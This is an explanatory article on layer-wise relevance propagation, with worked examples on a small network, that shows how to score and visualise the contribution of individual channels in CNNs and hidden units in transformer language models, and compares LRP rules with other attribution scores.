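# Explaining individual channels of a neural network with relevance propagation

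## Channels, heatmaps and layer-wise relevance propagation

Relevance propagation is a family of methods for explaining the output of a neural network. A neural network is a chain of layers that perform simple numerical operations, using weights learned from training examples. Each operation is easy to follow, but there are a great many of them. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues count 138 million weights in VGG-16, an image classifier and standard test case in this field, and about 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one small picture. Relevance propagation works backwards from the output, dividing it layer by layer among the parts that produced it, until every point of the input (a pixel in a picture, a moment in a recording) has a signed share, called its relevance.

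Most users look only at the relevance assigned to the input. The procedure also assigns relevance to everything between output and input, including the channels of a convolutional network, and these intermediate values can be used to explain a single channel. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) points out that they are by-products that need no extra computation, and that the literature has mostly ignored them.

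### Channels and nodes

A convolutional layer slides a small window along its input. At each position, it multiplies the values in the window by a set of weights, called the kernel or filter, and adds up the products, usually together with a constant called the bias. Because the kernel is the same at every position, it responds to the same pattern wherever that pattern occurs. A layer applies many kernels to the same input, and each produces a channel, or feature map, which is a grid if the input is a picture and a sequence if it is a time series. One position within a channel is a node, and the value at that position is the node's activation.

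The activation is usually the output of a rectified linear unit (ReLU) applied to the sum. The ReLU is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A node's receptive field is the stretch of input that can affect it. In the first layer, this is the window. It is wider in higher layers because each node draws on several nodes below, each with its own window.

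A network small enough to compute by hand illustrates all of this. Its input is the series (1, 2, 0, 1). Its one convolutional layer has two channels, no biases, a window of two inputs and a stride of 2, so the window moves two steps at a time. In each channel, the first node's receptive field is the first two inputs, and the second node's is the last two. Channel A has the kernel (1, 1) and adds the two inputs in its window. Channel B has the kernel (-1, 1) and subtracts the earlier input from the later one, so it responds to a rise.

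A1 = 1 + 2 = 3, and A2 = 0 + 1 = 1

B1 = -1 + 2 = 1, and B2 = -0 + 1 = 1

All four sums are positive, so the ReLU leaves them alone. The output layer then combines the nodes:

output = A1 + 2·A2 - B1 - B2 = 3 + 2 - 1 - 1 = 3

### What a heatmap is

A heatmap scores every input point by its contribution to one particular output and displays the scores as colours over the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) set two requirements for such scores in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The scores should add up, at least approximately, to the output, and a positive score should mark evidence for the class in question and a negative score evidence against it.

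A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so both requirements are easy to meet by scoring input i as its weight times its value, w_i x_i. Deep networks are not linear, and the gradient, an obvious shortcut for them, measures how fast the output changes as an input changes rather than how much the input contributes to the output. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector, where the gradient shows what would make the picture more or less of a car rather than what makes it a car. In a linear model, the gradient with respect to input i is w_i for every picture, whether or not the feature is present.

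### The backward pass

Bach and colleagues' answer was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The idea of sending a prediction backwards through the graph of a network had a forerunner in work by Landecker and others on hierarchical networks, which Montavon and colleagues credit alongside it. LRP treats each layer as a small linear problem. Let i be a node in one layer, a_i its activation, j a node in the layer above, and w_ij the weight between them. The contribution of i to j is

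z_ij = a_i w_ij

and the sum of all contributions to j is z_j. Suppose that j already holds a relevance R_j. It then sends each node below it a message in proportion to what that node contributed:

R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) R_j

Node i adds up the messages that arrive from all the nodes it feeds:

R_i = Σ_j R_(i←j)

The procedure starts at the output and repeats these steps down to the input in a single pass. The output's relevance is its own value, which for a classifier is the raw score of a class before the scores become probabilities.

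The shares z_ij / z_j add up to one, so each layer passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, a property called conservation. Montavon and colleagues compare it to electric current, which is conserved at every junction of a circuit and therefore across the whole circuit. A bias also contributes to z_j and takes a share of the relevance, so the total is conserved only if the biases' shares are included. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) includes them on VGG-16 and finds the class score conserved up to floating-point rounding error.

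Conserving relevance does not guarantee a meaningful explanation. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many different formulas can satisfy, and they construct one that conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign as the output. Under that formula, no part of an image could count as evidence against the prediction, which is seldom believable. The meaning of the explanation depends on the rule chosen for dividing relevance at each node.

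In the small network the output holds relevance 3, and the contributions to it are 3, 2, -1 and -1. They already add up to 3, so each node's relevance equals its contribution: 3 for A1, 2 for A2, and -1 each for B1 and B2. One layer down, A1 got 1 from the first input and 2 from the second, and passes back exactly those amounts. A2 got everything from the fourth input and sends it 2. B1 is the interesting case. Its activation is -1 + 2 = 1 and its relevance is -1, so the first input receives (-1/1)·(-1) = 1 and the second receives (2/1)·(-1) = -2. B2 sends -1 to the fourth input. The totals are:

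- first input: 1 + 1 = 2
- second input: 2 - 2 = 0
- third input: 0 + 0 = 0
- fourth input: 2 - 1 = 1

The heatmap is (2, 0, 0, 1), which adds up to 3, as it should. Part of the first input's score comes from a double negative, because this input lowers B1 and B1 lowers the output.

The second input gets zero relevance, even though it is the largest value in the series and feeds both channels, because it raises the output by 2 through channel A and lowers it by 2 through channel B. The third input also gets zero, but because its value is 0 and it contributes nothing, so the two inputs look the same in the heatmap.

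The second input's zero is correct in one sense. As long as all four nodes stay positive, the network's output equals 2·x1 + 3·x3 + x4, which does not depend on x2. Multiplying these slopes by the inputs gives (2, 0, 0, 1) again, because in ReLU networks the basic form of LRP is identical to gradient times input, as Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*. The scores therefore share that method's implicit reference point, an input of all zeros, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) observes. This is why the third input, which is zero, has no relevance despite having the steepest slope. But deleting an input with a zero score can still change the output. If the second input changes from 2 to 0, A1 falls to 1 and the sum at B1 becomes negative, so the ReLU sets B1 to zero and the output drops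 from 3 to 2.

### The propagation rules

The formula above is the rule LRP-0. Its weakness is the division by z_j. If a node receives contributions of 100 and -99, their sum is 1, and the rule sends out messages of 100 and -99 times the node's relevance. The other common rules all change how a node divides its relevance.

The epsilon rule, also from Bach and colleagues, adds a small constant ε, with the same sign as z_j, to the denominator to keep it away from zero. Where contributions are weak or contradict each other, ε absorbs much of the relevance, so only the stronger effects reach the lower layers and the total relevance shrinks as it propagates.

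The gamma rule gives positive weights more influence by replacing each weight w with w + γ·max(0, w). Negative contributions still count, but relatively less. The z-plus rule uses only positive weights, so a positive output yields a heatmap without negative scores. It is the limit of the gamma rule as γ goes to infinity. It is also the special case α = 1, β = 0 of the alpha-beta rule, which divides relevance separately over positive and negative contributions and weights the two parts by α and β.

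The flat rule gives every node in the window an equal share of relevance, regardless of activations and weights. This suits a user who wants to see which receptive fields matter but does not need the detail inside them.

The rules give these results on the small network. The values of ε and γ are far larger than usual, to make their effect visible.

| Rule | Share of R_j that goes to node i | Heatmap | Sum |
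|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | z_ij / z_j | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | z_ij / (z_j + ε), for positive z_j | (0.94, 0.38, 0, 0.38) | 1.69 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | as LRP-0, with w + γ·max(0, w) for each weight w | (0.88, 1, 0, 1.13) | 3 |
| Z-plus | as LRP-0, with max(0, w) for each weight w | (0.6, 1.2, 0, 1.2) | 3 |
| LRP-0 at the output, flat at the input | 1 / (number of nodes in the window) | (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | 3 |

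Under the z-plus rule, the second input's relevance rises from zero to a tie for the highest, because the rule discards channel B and nothing cancels the remaining contribution. The flat rule assigns a relevance of 0.5 to the third input, even though its value is zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists this kind of problem among the formal defects of LRP, since under certain rules an input can receive relevance even when the function does not depend on it.

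The choice of rule is not entirely arbitrary, because Taylor expansion justifies most of the rules. It approximates a function near a reference point by its slope there. Expanding a whole deep network at once works badly, because its slopes are erratic and a sensible reference point is hard to find. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one node at a time. Samek and colleagues treat the relevance of node j as its activation times a constant c_j. An active ReLU node is linear, so the expansion is exact, and input i receives (a_i - r_i) w_ij c_j, where r_i is the value of that input at the reference point. Different reference points produce different rules. The origin gives LRP-0, a point a small part of the way from the origin to the actual activations gives the epsilon rule, and a point at the hinge of the ReLU, closer to the data, gives the gamma rule. The flat rule has no such derivation.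 The weak step in the argument is treating c_j as constant, because it also depends on the activations. Samek and colleagues argue that two nested sums dilute this dependence, which is plausible but not proven.

### Why different layers get different rules

Early applications of LRP used one rule for the whole network. Current practice combines several, chosen to suit each layer. Near the output there are usually a few fully connected layers, in which every node feeds every node above it. Evidence for and against a class is most clearly separated in these layers, and LRP-0 or epsilon preserves that distinction. The many convolutional layers below are strongly nonlinear in combination, and LRP-0 produces noisy heatmaps because it follows every change in the gradient through them. In these layers it is also hard to tell whether a particular pixel counts for or against the class. Samek and colleagues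 therefore recommend rules that prefer positive contributions, such as gamma or z-plus, which assign relevance to groups of neighbouring pixels together. The first layer gets either the flat rule or a rule that accounts for the range of pixel values, because gamma and z-plus assume that activations are never negative, and pixel values often are after the usual preprocessing.

The recipes differ in which rule they use for each layer. The VGG-16 example in Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016) uses gamma with γ = 0.25 in the lower convolutional layers, epsilon in the upper ones, LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, and a separate rule for the pixels. Samek and colleagues illustrate the method with epsilon in the fully connected layers and z-plus in the convolutional ones. Zennit, a software library for relevance propagation, offers a ready-made combination called EpsilonPlusFlat.

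For some years, the case for combining rules rested on people preferring the look of the resulting heatmaps. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested it quantitatively, using pictures in which a box marks the object. They measured the fraction of positive relevance that fell inside the box, corrected for the size of the box. A heatmap that spreads relevance evenly over the picture scores 1. They tested CaffeNet, a fairly shallow network, on about 10,000 pictures from the Pascal VOC collection, and the deeper VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet.

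| Rules | CaffeNet, Pascal VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Z-plus in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Alpha-beta with α = 2 in every layer | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| Combination, with z-plus in the convolutional layers | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Combination, with α = 2 in the convolutional layers and flat at the input | 2.72 | 1.90 |

LRP-0 does better than z-plus on the shallow network and worse on the deep one, as one would expect if its noise grows with depth. The best combination of rules performs best on both networks. On VGG-16, however, the combination with z-plus does no better than a single alpha-beta rule used throughout. Single rules also had trouble telling classes apart. For a picture of a cat and a dog, they produced nearly the same heatmap whichever animal the user asked about, while the combined rules highlighted different areas.

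The strength of this evidence depends on whether the networks rely on the objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this by covering either the object or its surroundings, and covering the object lowered the class score more sharply. The measure is therefore reasonable for comparing rules, but it is coarse, because a heatmap can fall entirely on a dog and still be wrong about which parts of the dog mattered.

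### Three questions about a channel

None of these rules changes the last step, which adds up all the messages each input receives. In the earlier example, this step turned +2 through channel A and -2 through channel B into zero. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) describes relevance as a flow along paths that run from input to output with one node in each layer. The relevance of a node is the sum over all the paths that pass through it. An input's score in the ordinary heatmap is therefore the sum over every path that starts at that input, whatever channels the path goes through. Explaining a particular channel requires stopping the addition earlier or grouping the paths differently.

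One can ask three questions about a channel. The first is how much it contributes to the output, which is a single signed number for a given input. The second is what in the input activates the channel, which depends only on the channel and the layers below it. The third is what in the input reaches the output through the channel, which also depends on the layers above. In the small network, the output layer counts A2 twice and A1 once, so the fourth input has more weight in the output through channel A than in channel A's own activations. Concept Relevance Propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, addresses the third question.

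## How much a channel contributes to an output

The backward pass through the small network gave relevances of 3 and 2 to the two nodes of channel A, and -1 to each node of channel B. Adding them up within each channel gives 5 for channel A and -2 for channel B. This sum is the channel relevance. If R_p is the relevance of the node at position p, the relevance of channel c is

R_c = Σ_p R_p, over all positions p in channel c

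It always refers to one input and one output. Because of conservation, the two scores add up to the network's output, 3.

The addition is the only extra work, and a user who needs only channel scores can stop the backward pass at that layer. Achtibat and colleagues point out that one can also take the sum closer to the input. If only channel A's relevance continues towards the input, it spreads over the inputs as (1, 2, 0, 2), which still totals 5. Xiong and colleagues call channel relevance a marginal relevance because it adds up the relevance of all paths through the channel, just as a marginal probability adds up the probabilities of all joint outcomes that contain an event.

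### What the sign means

Channel B has a negative relevance although both its activations are positive. It responds to a rise in the series, and the series does rise, but a rise counts as evidence against this output. The sign of the relevance depends on the output as well as the channel, so the same activations would have a positive relevance for a second output with positive weights on channel B.

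Under most rules, a node with an activation of zero has a relevance of zero, so a channel that doesn't detect its pattern anywhere in the picture also has a relevance of zero. If the network recognises a class partly by the absence of that pattern, the relevance scores don't show the channel's contribution.

The sign also depends on the propagation rule. With the gamma rule (γ = 1) at the output layer, the scores in the small network are 3.75 and -0.75. With the z-plus rule, which discards channel B, they are 3 and 0. When the fully connected layers use the epsilon rule and the convolutional layers use z-plus, the negative signs come from the fully connected layers, and z-plus only propagates them backward. Channel scores from two studies are comparable only if the studies used the same rules.

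### Sums, maxima and averages

One can take a channel's highest relevance at any position instead of summing its relevance over all positions. Achtibat and colleagues use both measures to search a dataset for pictures in which a channel matters. The sum favours patterns that cover much of the picture, while the maximum favours patterns that matter a great deal in one spot. In their picture of a dog, a channel for fur has a higher total than a channel for eyes, but the eye looks more important in the heatmap because the eye channel's relevance falls on far fewer pixels.

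Only the sum of a channel's relevance over positions measures its contribution to the output. In the small network, the maxima are 3 and -1, which do not add up to the output. A channel with relevance 4 at one position and -4 at another has a maximum of 4 and a sum of zero. Zero is the correct net contribution, but it hides two strong effects, just as the ordinary heatmap hid the effects of the second input.

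Averaging a channel's relevance over many inputs describes its general role. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola et al., 2026) defines a global explanation as the expected value of the individual explanations over the data. Positive and negative values can cancel in this average too. A channel that adds 4 to an output in half the pictures and subtracts 4 in the other half averages zero, the same as a channel that never contributes. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which scores the inputs of forecasting models, averages absolute values instead. This prevents cancellation but discards the sign. Either average will be low for a channel that detects something rare, even if the channel determines the output whenever it responds. It therefore usually makes sense to average over inputs from one class, using the relevance for that class's output.

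Conservation also makes scores comparable across layers. The channels of each layer divide up the same total, so a score of a tenth of that total means the same in every layer. Adding scores from different layers, however, would count the same relevance more than once, because it passes through each layer in turn. To allow such sums, Xiong and colleagues define an alternative score that splits the relevance of each path evenly among the nodes on it.

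They also show what happens when relevance is not conserved. They trained a recurrent network on series of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the label. Such a network processes a series one step at a time, so it behaves like a very deep network. Under a rule that multiplies the total relevance by 1.5 at every layer, the earliest steps received enormous scores. After they normalised the rule, step 80 scored highest.

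### Other scores for a channel

There are many other ways to score a channel, and papers often call all of them "importance". In the formulas below, a_p is the activation at position p, g_p is the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, and n is the number of positions.

The simplest measure of a channel's contribution is its mean activation, (1/n) Σ a_p, which is 2 for channel A and 1 for channel B. The mean activation depends only on the layers up to the channel, so it is the same for every output. It is also never negative after a ReLU. A channel can have a high mean activation and still have no effect on the output.

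Gradient times activation, Σ g_p a_p, takes the layers above into account. In ReLU networks, it is equivalent to LRP-0 for hidden nodes as well as for inputs, so it also gives 5 and -2.

Grad-CAM is a popular heatmap method that multiplies each channel of a layer by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is the average gradient, (1/n) Σ g_p, which is 1.5 for channel A and -1 for channel B. *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) argues that this weight, like any gradient, measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

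Relevance-CAM therefore replaces the weight with Σ R_p, the channel relevance. Unlike the plain version, it starts the backward pass with the score z for the target class and -z/(N - 1) for each of the other N - 1 classes, so the starting values add up to zero. A channel that contributes the same share to every class's score then gets a weight of zero, and only channels that distinguish the target class from the others keep their weight.

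Lee and colleagues compared the two sets of weights on 2,000 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50, another standard image classifier. They kept the half of each picture that the heatmap rated highest and measured how far the probability of the class fell. With channels from the last convolutional layer, the average drop was 23 percent for Grad-CAM and 22 percent for Relevance-CAM. With channels from a much earlier layer, it was 75 percent for Grad-CAM and 39 percent for Relevance-CAM. Noise in the gradient would explain this pattern, since ResNet-50 has only an averaging step and a linear layer after its last convolution, and the gradient through those is exact. But the experiment tests the finished heatmaps, which also contain the activations, so it is only indirect evidence about the score of any single channel.

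Conductance comes from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?* It measures how the output builds up as the input changes gradually from a baseline x', such as a black picture, to the actual input x. The conductance of a node y is

Cond(y) = Σ_i (x_i - x'_i) ∫ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂x_i) dα

where F is the output, i runs over the inputs, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For a channel, one adds up the conductances of its nodes. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) proved that this is equivalent to a simpler procedure: follow the node's activation along the path, multiply each small change in it by the gradient at that point, and add up the products. Conductance is thus a version of gradient times activation that takes many small steps instead of one big one. The conductances in a layer add up to the difference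 between the output at x and the output at the baseline, which is a form of conservation.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested whether class averages of such scores identify informative channels. They took four groups of five ImageNet classes, selected a few filters of an Inception network by each score, and trained classifiers on those filters alone. With five filters, the classifiers were right 69 percent of the time using filters selected by conductance, 57 percent using gradient times activation and 47 percent using plain activation. With 20 filters, the figures were 88, 84 and 60 percent. These results show that the selected filters carry information about the class, but not that the original network relies on them.

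The most direct score is the drop in output under ablation. One sets the channel to zero, runs the network again and subtracts the new output from the old one. Removing channel A lowers the output from 3 to -2, a drop of 5. Removing channel B instead raises it from 3 to 5, a drop of -2.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, take into account that the effect of removing a channel depends on which other channels are present. Their score comes from the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the channels in the set S are active. Imagine switching the channels on one at a time in random order. The score of channel c is the average, over all possible orders, of the improvement when c joins:

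φ_c = average of V(S ∪ {c}) - V(S), where S is the set of channels already on

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing up the performance that gives zero to a channel with no effect, gives equal scores to interchangeable channels, and adds a channel's scores when performance measures are added. The performance measure V can be the score for one picture, but Ghorbani and Zou mostly use accuracy over many pictures, so their scores describe the model as a whole. They switch a channel off by fixing it at its average output rather than at zero, which keeps the input to later layers in its usual range.

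Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of orders in which filters can be switched on grows very quickly with the number of filters. Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders, skip the stages where too few filters are on for the network to work, and concentrate the sampling on filters whose place among the top 100 is still uncertain. In Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters, removing the top 20 lowered accuracy from 74 to 8 percent, while removing 20 random ones made no difference. LRP scores all the channels for one output in a single backward pass.

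Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, score channels without using the upper layers. They measure the overall strength of every channel in every training picture and fit a linear model that predicts the class from a small number of these strengths. A channel's score for a picture is its fitted weight times its strength in that picture. A high score shows that the channel tends to be active when the class is present, but the network itself might not use that channel.

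### When the scores agree

In the small network, most of these scores are 5 and -2 because the output is a linear readout of the channels, or a weighted sum of their activations. Each channel therefore contributes the sum of its weight times activation, regardless of the other channels' activations. LRP-0, gradient times activation, conductance, Shapley value and ablation all give this value, as long as "off" means zero in each case. Mean activation and the Grad-CAM weight do not, because each contains only one of the two factors.

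The choice of baseline matters even here. Ghorbani and Zou switch a channel off by setting it to its average, so a channel that is equally active in every picture gets a score of zero, although its relevance may be large.

The scores differ when the readout is nonlinear, as two small examples show. In both, channels C and D have one node each with an activation of 1, and the output is 1. In the first, the output is min(1, C + D), so either channel alone is enough. In the second, the output is max(0, C + D - 1), so both are necessary. The table gives each channel's score, with zero as the baseline and the output as V.

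| Score | Formula | Small network (A, B) | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel relevance, LRP-0 | Σ R_p | 5, -2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean activation | (1/n) Σ a_p | 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | Σ g_p a_p | 5, -2 | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM weight | (1/n) Σ g_p | 1.5, -1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conductance | Σ ∫ g_p da_p | 5, -2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | average of V(S ∪ {c}) - V(S) | 5, -2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
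| Ablation | output with c minus output without c | 5, -2 | 0 | 1 |

In the first case, ablation gives each channel a score of zero, because the other channel is enough to keep the output the same. In the second, it gives each channel full credit, so the two scores add up to twice the output. Conductance and the Shapley value split the output evenly in both cases. The gradient is zero in the first case because the output has reached its cap and small changes in the channels no longer affect it, a problem known as saturation.

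LRP-0 agrees with conductance in the first case and with ablation in the second. In the second case, the scores of 1 and 1 still satisfy conservation because the constant -1 receives a relevance of -1. The 0.5 in the first case depends on treating the cap as a single activation function, through which LRP passes relevance unchanged. If we instead build the same function from a ReLU and two constants, as 1 - max(0, 1 - C - D), the outer constant receives all the relevance and both channels get zero. So LRP-0 can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, and a channel's relevance does not in general predict the effect of removing it.

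### Same activation, opposite relevance

Achtibat and colleagues grouped the channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 by how similarly they activate, and found a cluster that responds to buttons and small tiles. Four of its channels (7, 94, 357 and 446) all activate on buttons or keys, in partly the same places. Someone judging by activation alone might take them for copies of one another and merge them.

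For a picture of a remote control, with the backward pass starting at "remote control", filters 7 and 94 have positive relevance and filter 357 has negative relevance. For a picture of a laptop, starting at "laptop", the signs are nearly reversed. Example pictures suggest this is because filters 7 and 94 respond best to round buttons, which remote controls have and laptops do not, while filter 357 responds best to the layout of a keyboard. Filter 446 is active for both pictures but has little or no relevance for either. It seems to detect a kind of button that fits neither class, and it is highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard".

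If the four filters were merged and their scores added up, the positive and negative parts would largely cancel, and the explanation would no longer show the distinction between the two classes. Mean activation could not have shown this distinction either, because it does not depend on the output.

The demonstration rests on a few example pictures, and the signs come from heatmaps rather than from a count over many images. The picture and the class also changed together, so part of the reversal could be due to the picture. Running the pass twice on the same picture, starting once from each class, would settle this with little computation.

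### What a single number leaves out

Summing a channel's relevance over all positions discards where in the image that relevance lies. Channel A's relevance is 5 because its nodes have 3 and 2, but 5 and 0 would give the same score, and so would 9 and -4. A user who learns that filter 357 has positive relevance for "laptop" cannot tell whether the evidence is on the keyboard or on a tiled wall in the background. A heatmap of only the relevance that passes through that channel shows where it is.

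The score also doesn't show which pattern a channel detects. The backward pass identifies a channel only by its number, so Achtibat and colleagues had to look at example pictures to connect filter 357 with keyboards. They suspect that researchers ignored the intermediate relevances for so long because a ranking of features that nobody can identify explains very little.

### Hidden units of language models

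Most current language models are transformers, which have no convolutional channels. The closest equivalent is a hidden unit of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small fully connected network in each layer. A transformer represents text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then the MLP processes each token separately with the same weights. Each hidden unit therefore produces one activation per token, like a channel whose window is one position wide. Combining the unit's relevance over all tokens gives the counterpart of channel relevance.

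*CRANE* (2026) computes such scores to find the units that a multilingual model uses for a particular language. It runs LRP back to the MLP units to get a relevance for each unit at each token, then aggregates these into one score per unit. A score taken only at the final token can miss the largest contributions. *ADAG* (2026) measured how much every MLP unit in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, contributed to the prediction of the next token in 100 web documents. In the first layer, the largest contribution came from a unit at an earlier token more than half of the time.

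Most of the propagation rules in this work come from *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024). *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) still uses them for models that process both pictures and text. Transformers need their own rules because, unlike the networks discussed so far, they multiply activations together. If a node multiplies 2 by 3, gradient times input gives each factor a score of 6, for a total of 12 when the output is only 6. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) showed that gradient times input violates conservation in transformers and traced the failure to the attention heads and to layer normalisation, which rescales each token's activations.

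AttnLRP keeps the epsilon rule for the linear layers of language models. An activation function has one input and one output, so all the relevance of the output goes to the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations did not propagate any relevance through the MLP blocks, which left the units in those blocks without scores.

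The hard part is the softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores x_i into positive weights s_i that add up to one. If R_i is the relevance that arrives at weight i, AttnLRP passes on

x_i (R_i - s_i Σ_j R_j)

to the raw score. These amounts do not add up to the incoming relevance. The remainder goes to a hidden bias, because a softmax with only zeros as input still gives every token an equal weight instead of zero.

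*XAI for Transformers* more simply treats the attention weights as constants. This conserves relevance, but none of it flows into the computation that determines which tokens to attend to. A unit whose only effect is to direct a later attention head to the right word would therefore score zero. AttnLRP can give such a unit a score, but it loses some relevance to the bias. Neither treatment is obviously right, and the choice matters more for hidden units than for input heatmaps because directing attention may be a hidden unit's only effect.

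Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use constant attention weights and split the relevance of a product equally, so that the factors 2 and 3 get 3 each. They write the relevance of a unit as its activation a times a coefficient ρ, which summarises everything the backward pass found above the unit. They then replace a with the difference between the unit's activations on two prompts, for example two sentences in which the giver and the receiver of an object have swapped names:

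score = (a on the second prompt - a on the first prompt) · ρ

This estimates how the output would change if one copied the activation from the second prompt into the first. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the estimates matched the measured changes far better than those from the plain gradient.

The rules of LRP are still changing. *Revisiting LRP* found that earlier versions lose relevance because they ignore the positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents word order. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps for computing gradients, so LRP no longer needs a separate implementation for each architecture. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative to LRP that uses a different decomposition to score all the components of a transformer in one forward and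 one backward pass.

Like a channel's score, a hidden unit's score does not show what the unit responds to. AttnLRP gives the example of a model that completes the prompt "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". Relevance scores identify a unit that matters for this answer, and the prompts that activate it most strongly are about freezing, winter and January. Switching this unit off and activating a unit for dry climates changed the answer to "Desert".

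## Which parts of the input activate a channel

LRP can start at any node of a network, and its scores explain the value it starts from. When it starts at the nodes of a channel, it divides the channel's activation among the inputs. The layers above the channel don't affect the result, so the heatmap explains why the channel is active, regardless of what the network predicts.

### Channel-LRP

Cho, Lee and Choi (2020), in *Interpretation of Deep Temporal Representations by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Units*, applied this idea to time-series networks. They called it Unit-LRP and started from the output of a whole channel. Cho, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Nodes*, call it Channel-LRP and start only at the nodes where the channel is highly activated. The procedure has five steps:

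1. Run the dataset through the network and collect the channel's activations at every position of every series.
2. Find the threshold T that 5 percent of these activations exceed, so that P(a > T) = 0.05. Each channel has its own threshold.
3. Run the series of interest through the network and select the channel's nodes with activations above T.
4. Give each selected node a starting relevance and every other node in the layer zero. The natural choice is the node's own activation, just as ordinary LRP starts with the output's own value.
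5. Propagate the relevance down to the input with the usual rules.

Relevance can only reach inputs in the receptive fields of the selected nodes. If the channel never exceeds its threshold in a series, the heatmap is empty, which is reasonable because the channel detected little of its pattern there. The threshold works less well for a channel that is active at fewer than 5 percent of positions, because no value of T satisfies the equation exactly and the obvious substitute, T = 0, selects every active node, however weak.

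Cho, Lee and Choi also estimated how stable the scores are. They repeated the backward pass 300 times, each time switching off each node with a probability of one half, and computed the mean and variance of each point's relevance. A low variance shows that the score doesn't depend on a few particular nodes, though the score could still be wrong. In recordings of hand gestures, 945 time steps long, the relevance for one channel in the second layer fell on the highest peaks, and for another on the lowest points. In recordings of brain activity, some relevance fell before and after the period when the channel was highly activated. Channel-LRP would miss those points because it doesn't start at the weaker nodes that respond to them.

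A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Internal Activation Patterns in Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Finding Prototypes* (Cho, Chang and colleagues, 2021), plotted each point's relevance against its value. Points far from the mean generally had higher relevance. This may partly be an artefact of LRP-0, which multiplies each input by a slope. If the series have a mean of zero, points far from the mean tend to get high relevance whatever the channel detects.

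### Which nodes to start from

In the small network from the first section, with the input (1, 2, 0, 1), LRP-0 gives these heatmaps:

- starting at both nodes of channel A: (1, 2, 0, 1)
- starting only at A1, its strongest node: (1, 2, 0, 0)
- starting at both nodes of channel B: (-1, 2, 0, 1)

The heatmaps add up to 4, 3 and 2 respectively, matching the activations at which they started. The fourth input disappears from the second heatmap because that input affects only A2.

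The signs now describe each input's effect on the channel rather than on the output. The second input has a relevance of 2 for channel B because a higher value makes the rise steeper. In the backward pass from the output, the same connection carried a relevance of -2 because channel B lowers the output.

The heatmap also depends on the starting relevance. If both nodes of channel A start with a relevance of 1 instead of their activations, the heatmap becomes (0.33, 0.67, 0, 1). The fourth input now ranks first, although it contributes only to the weaker node.

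Starting at all nodes explains the channel's total activation, but contributions to neighbouring nodes can cancel. Suppose that channel B's window moves one step at a time and the input is (1, 2, 3, 6). The channel then has three nodes with activations 1, 1 and 3. Starting at all of them gives (-1, 0, 0, 6). The second and third inputs get zero because each raises one node by as much as it lowers the next. Starting at the strongest node alone gives (0, 0, -3, 6), which correctly marks the steepest rise.

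A single starting node therefore gives the clearest picture of what the channel responds to, and it is a common choice. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes it as typical of earlier methods that project activations back onto the image. However, the channel may detect its pattern in several places, and the heatmap shows only one. Starting at all nodes with activations above a threshold is a compromise that shows every strong response. Cancellation can still occur, since highly activated nodes are often neighbours with overlapping receptive fields. Propagating from each node separately avoids this but produces one heatmap per node.

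The propagation can start from values before or after the ReLU. The choice makes no difference for an active node, but an inactive node has an activation of zero after the ReLU and a negative sum before it. With the original input (1, 2, 0, 1) and a window that moves one step at a time, the sums in channel B are 1, -2 and 1. Starting after the ReLU gives (-1, 2, 0, 1), while starting before it gives (-1, 0, 0, 1), which no longer has the peak at the second input. Achtibat and colleagues describe a similar problem when ranking pictures by a channel's summed activation, because negative values can offset positive ones, and they suggest applying a ReLU first. Values from before the ReLU are mainly useful for explaining why a particular node is inactive.

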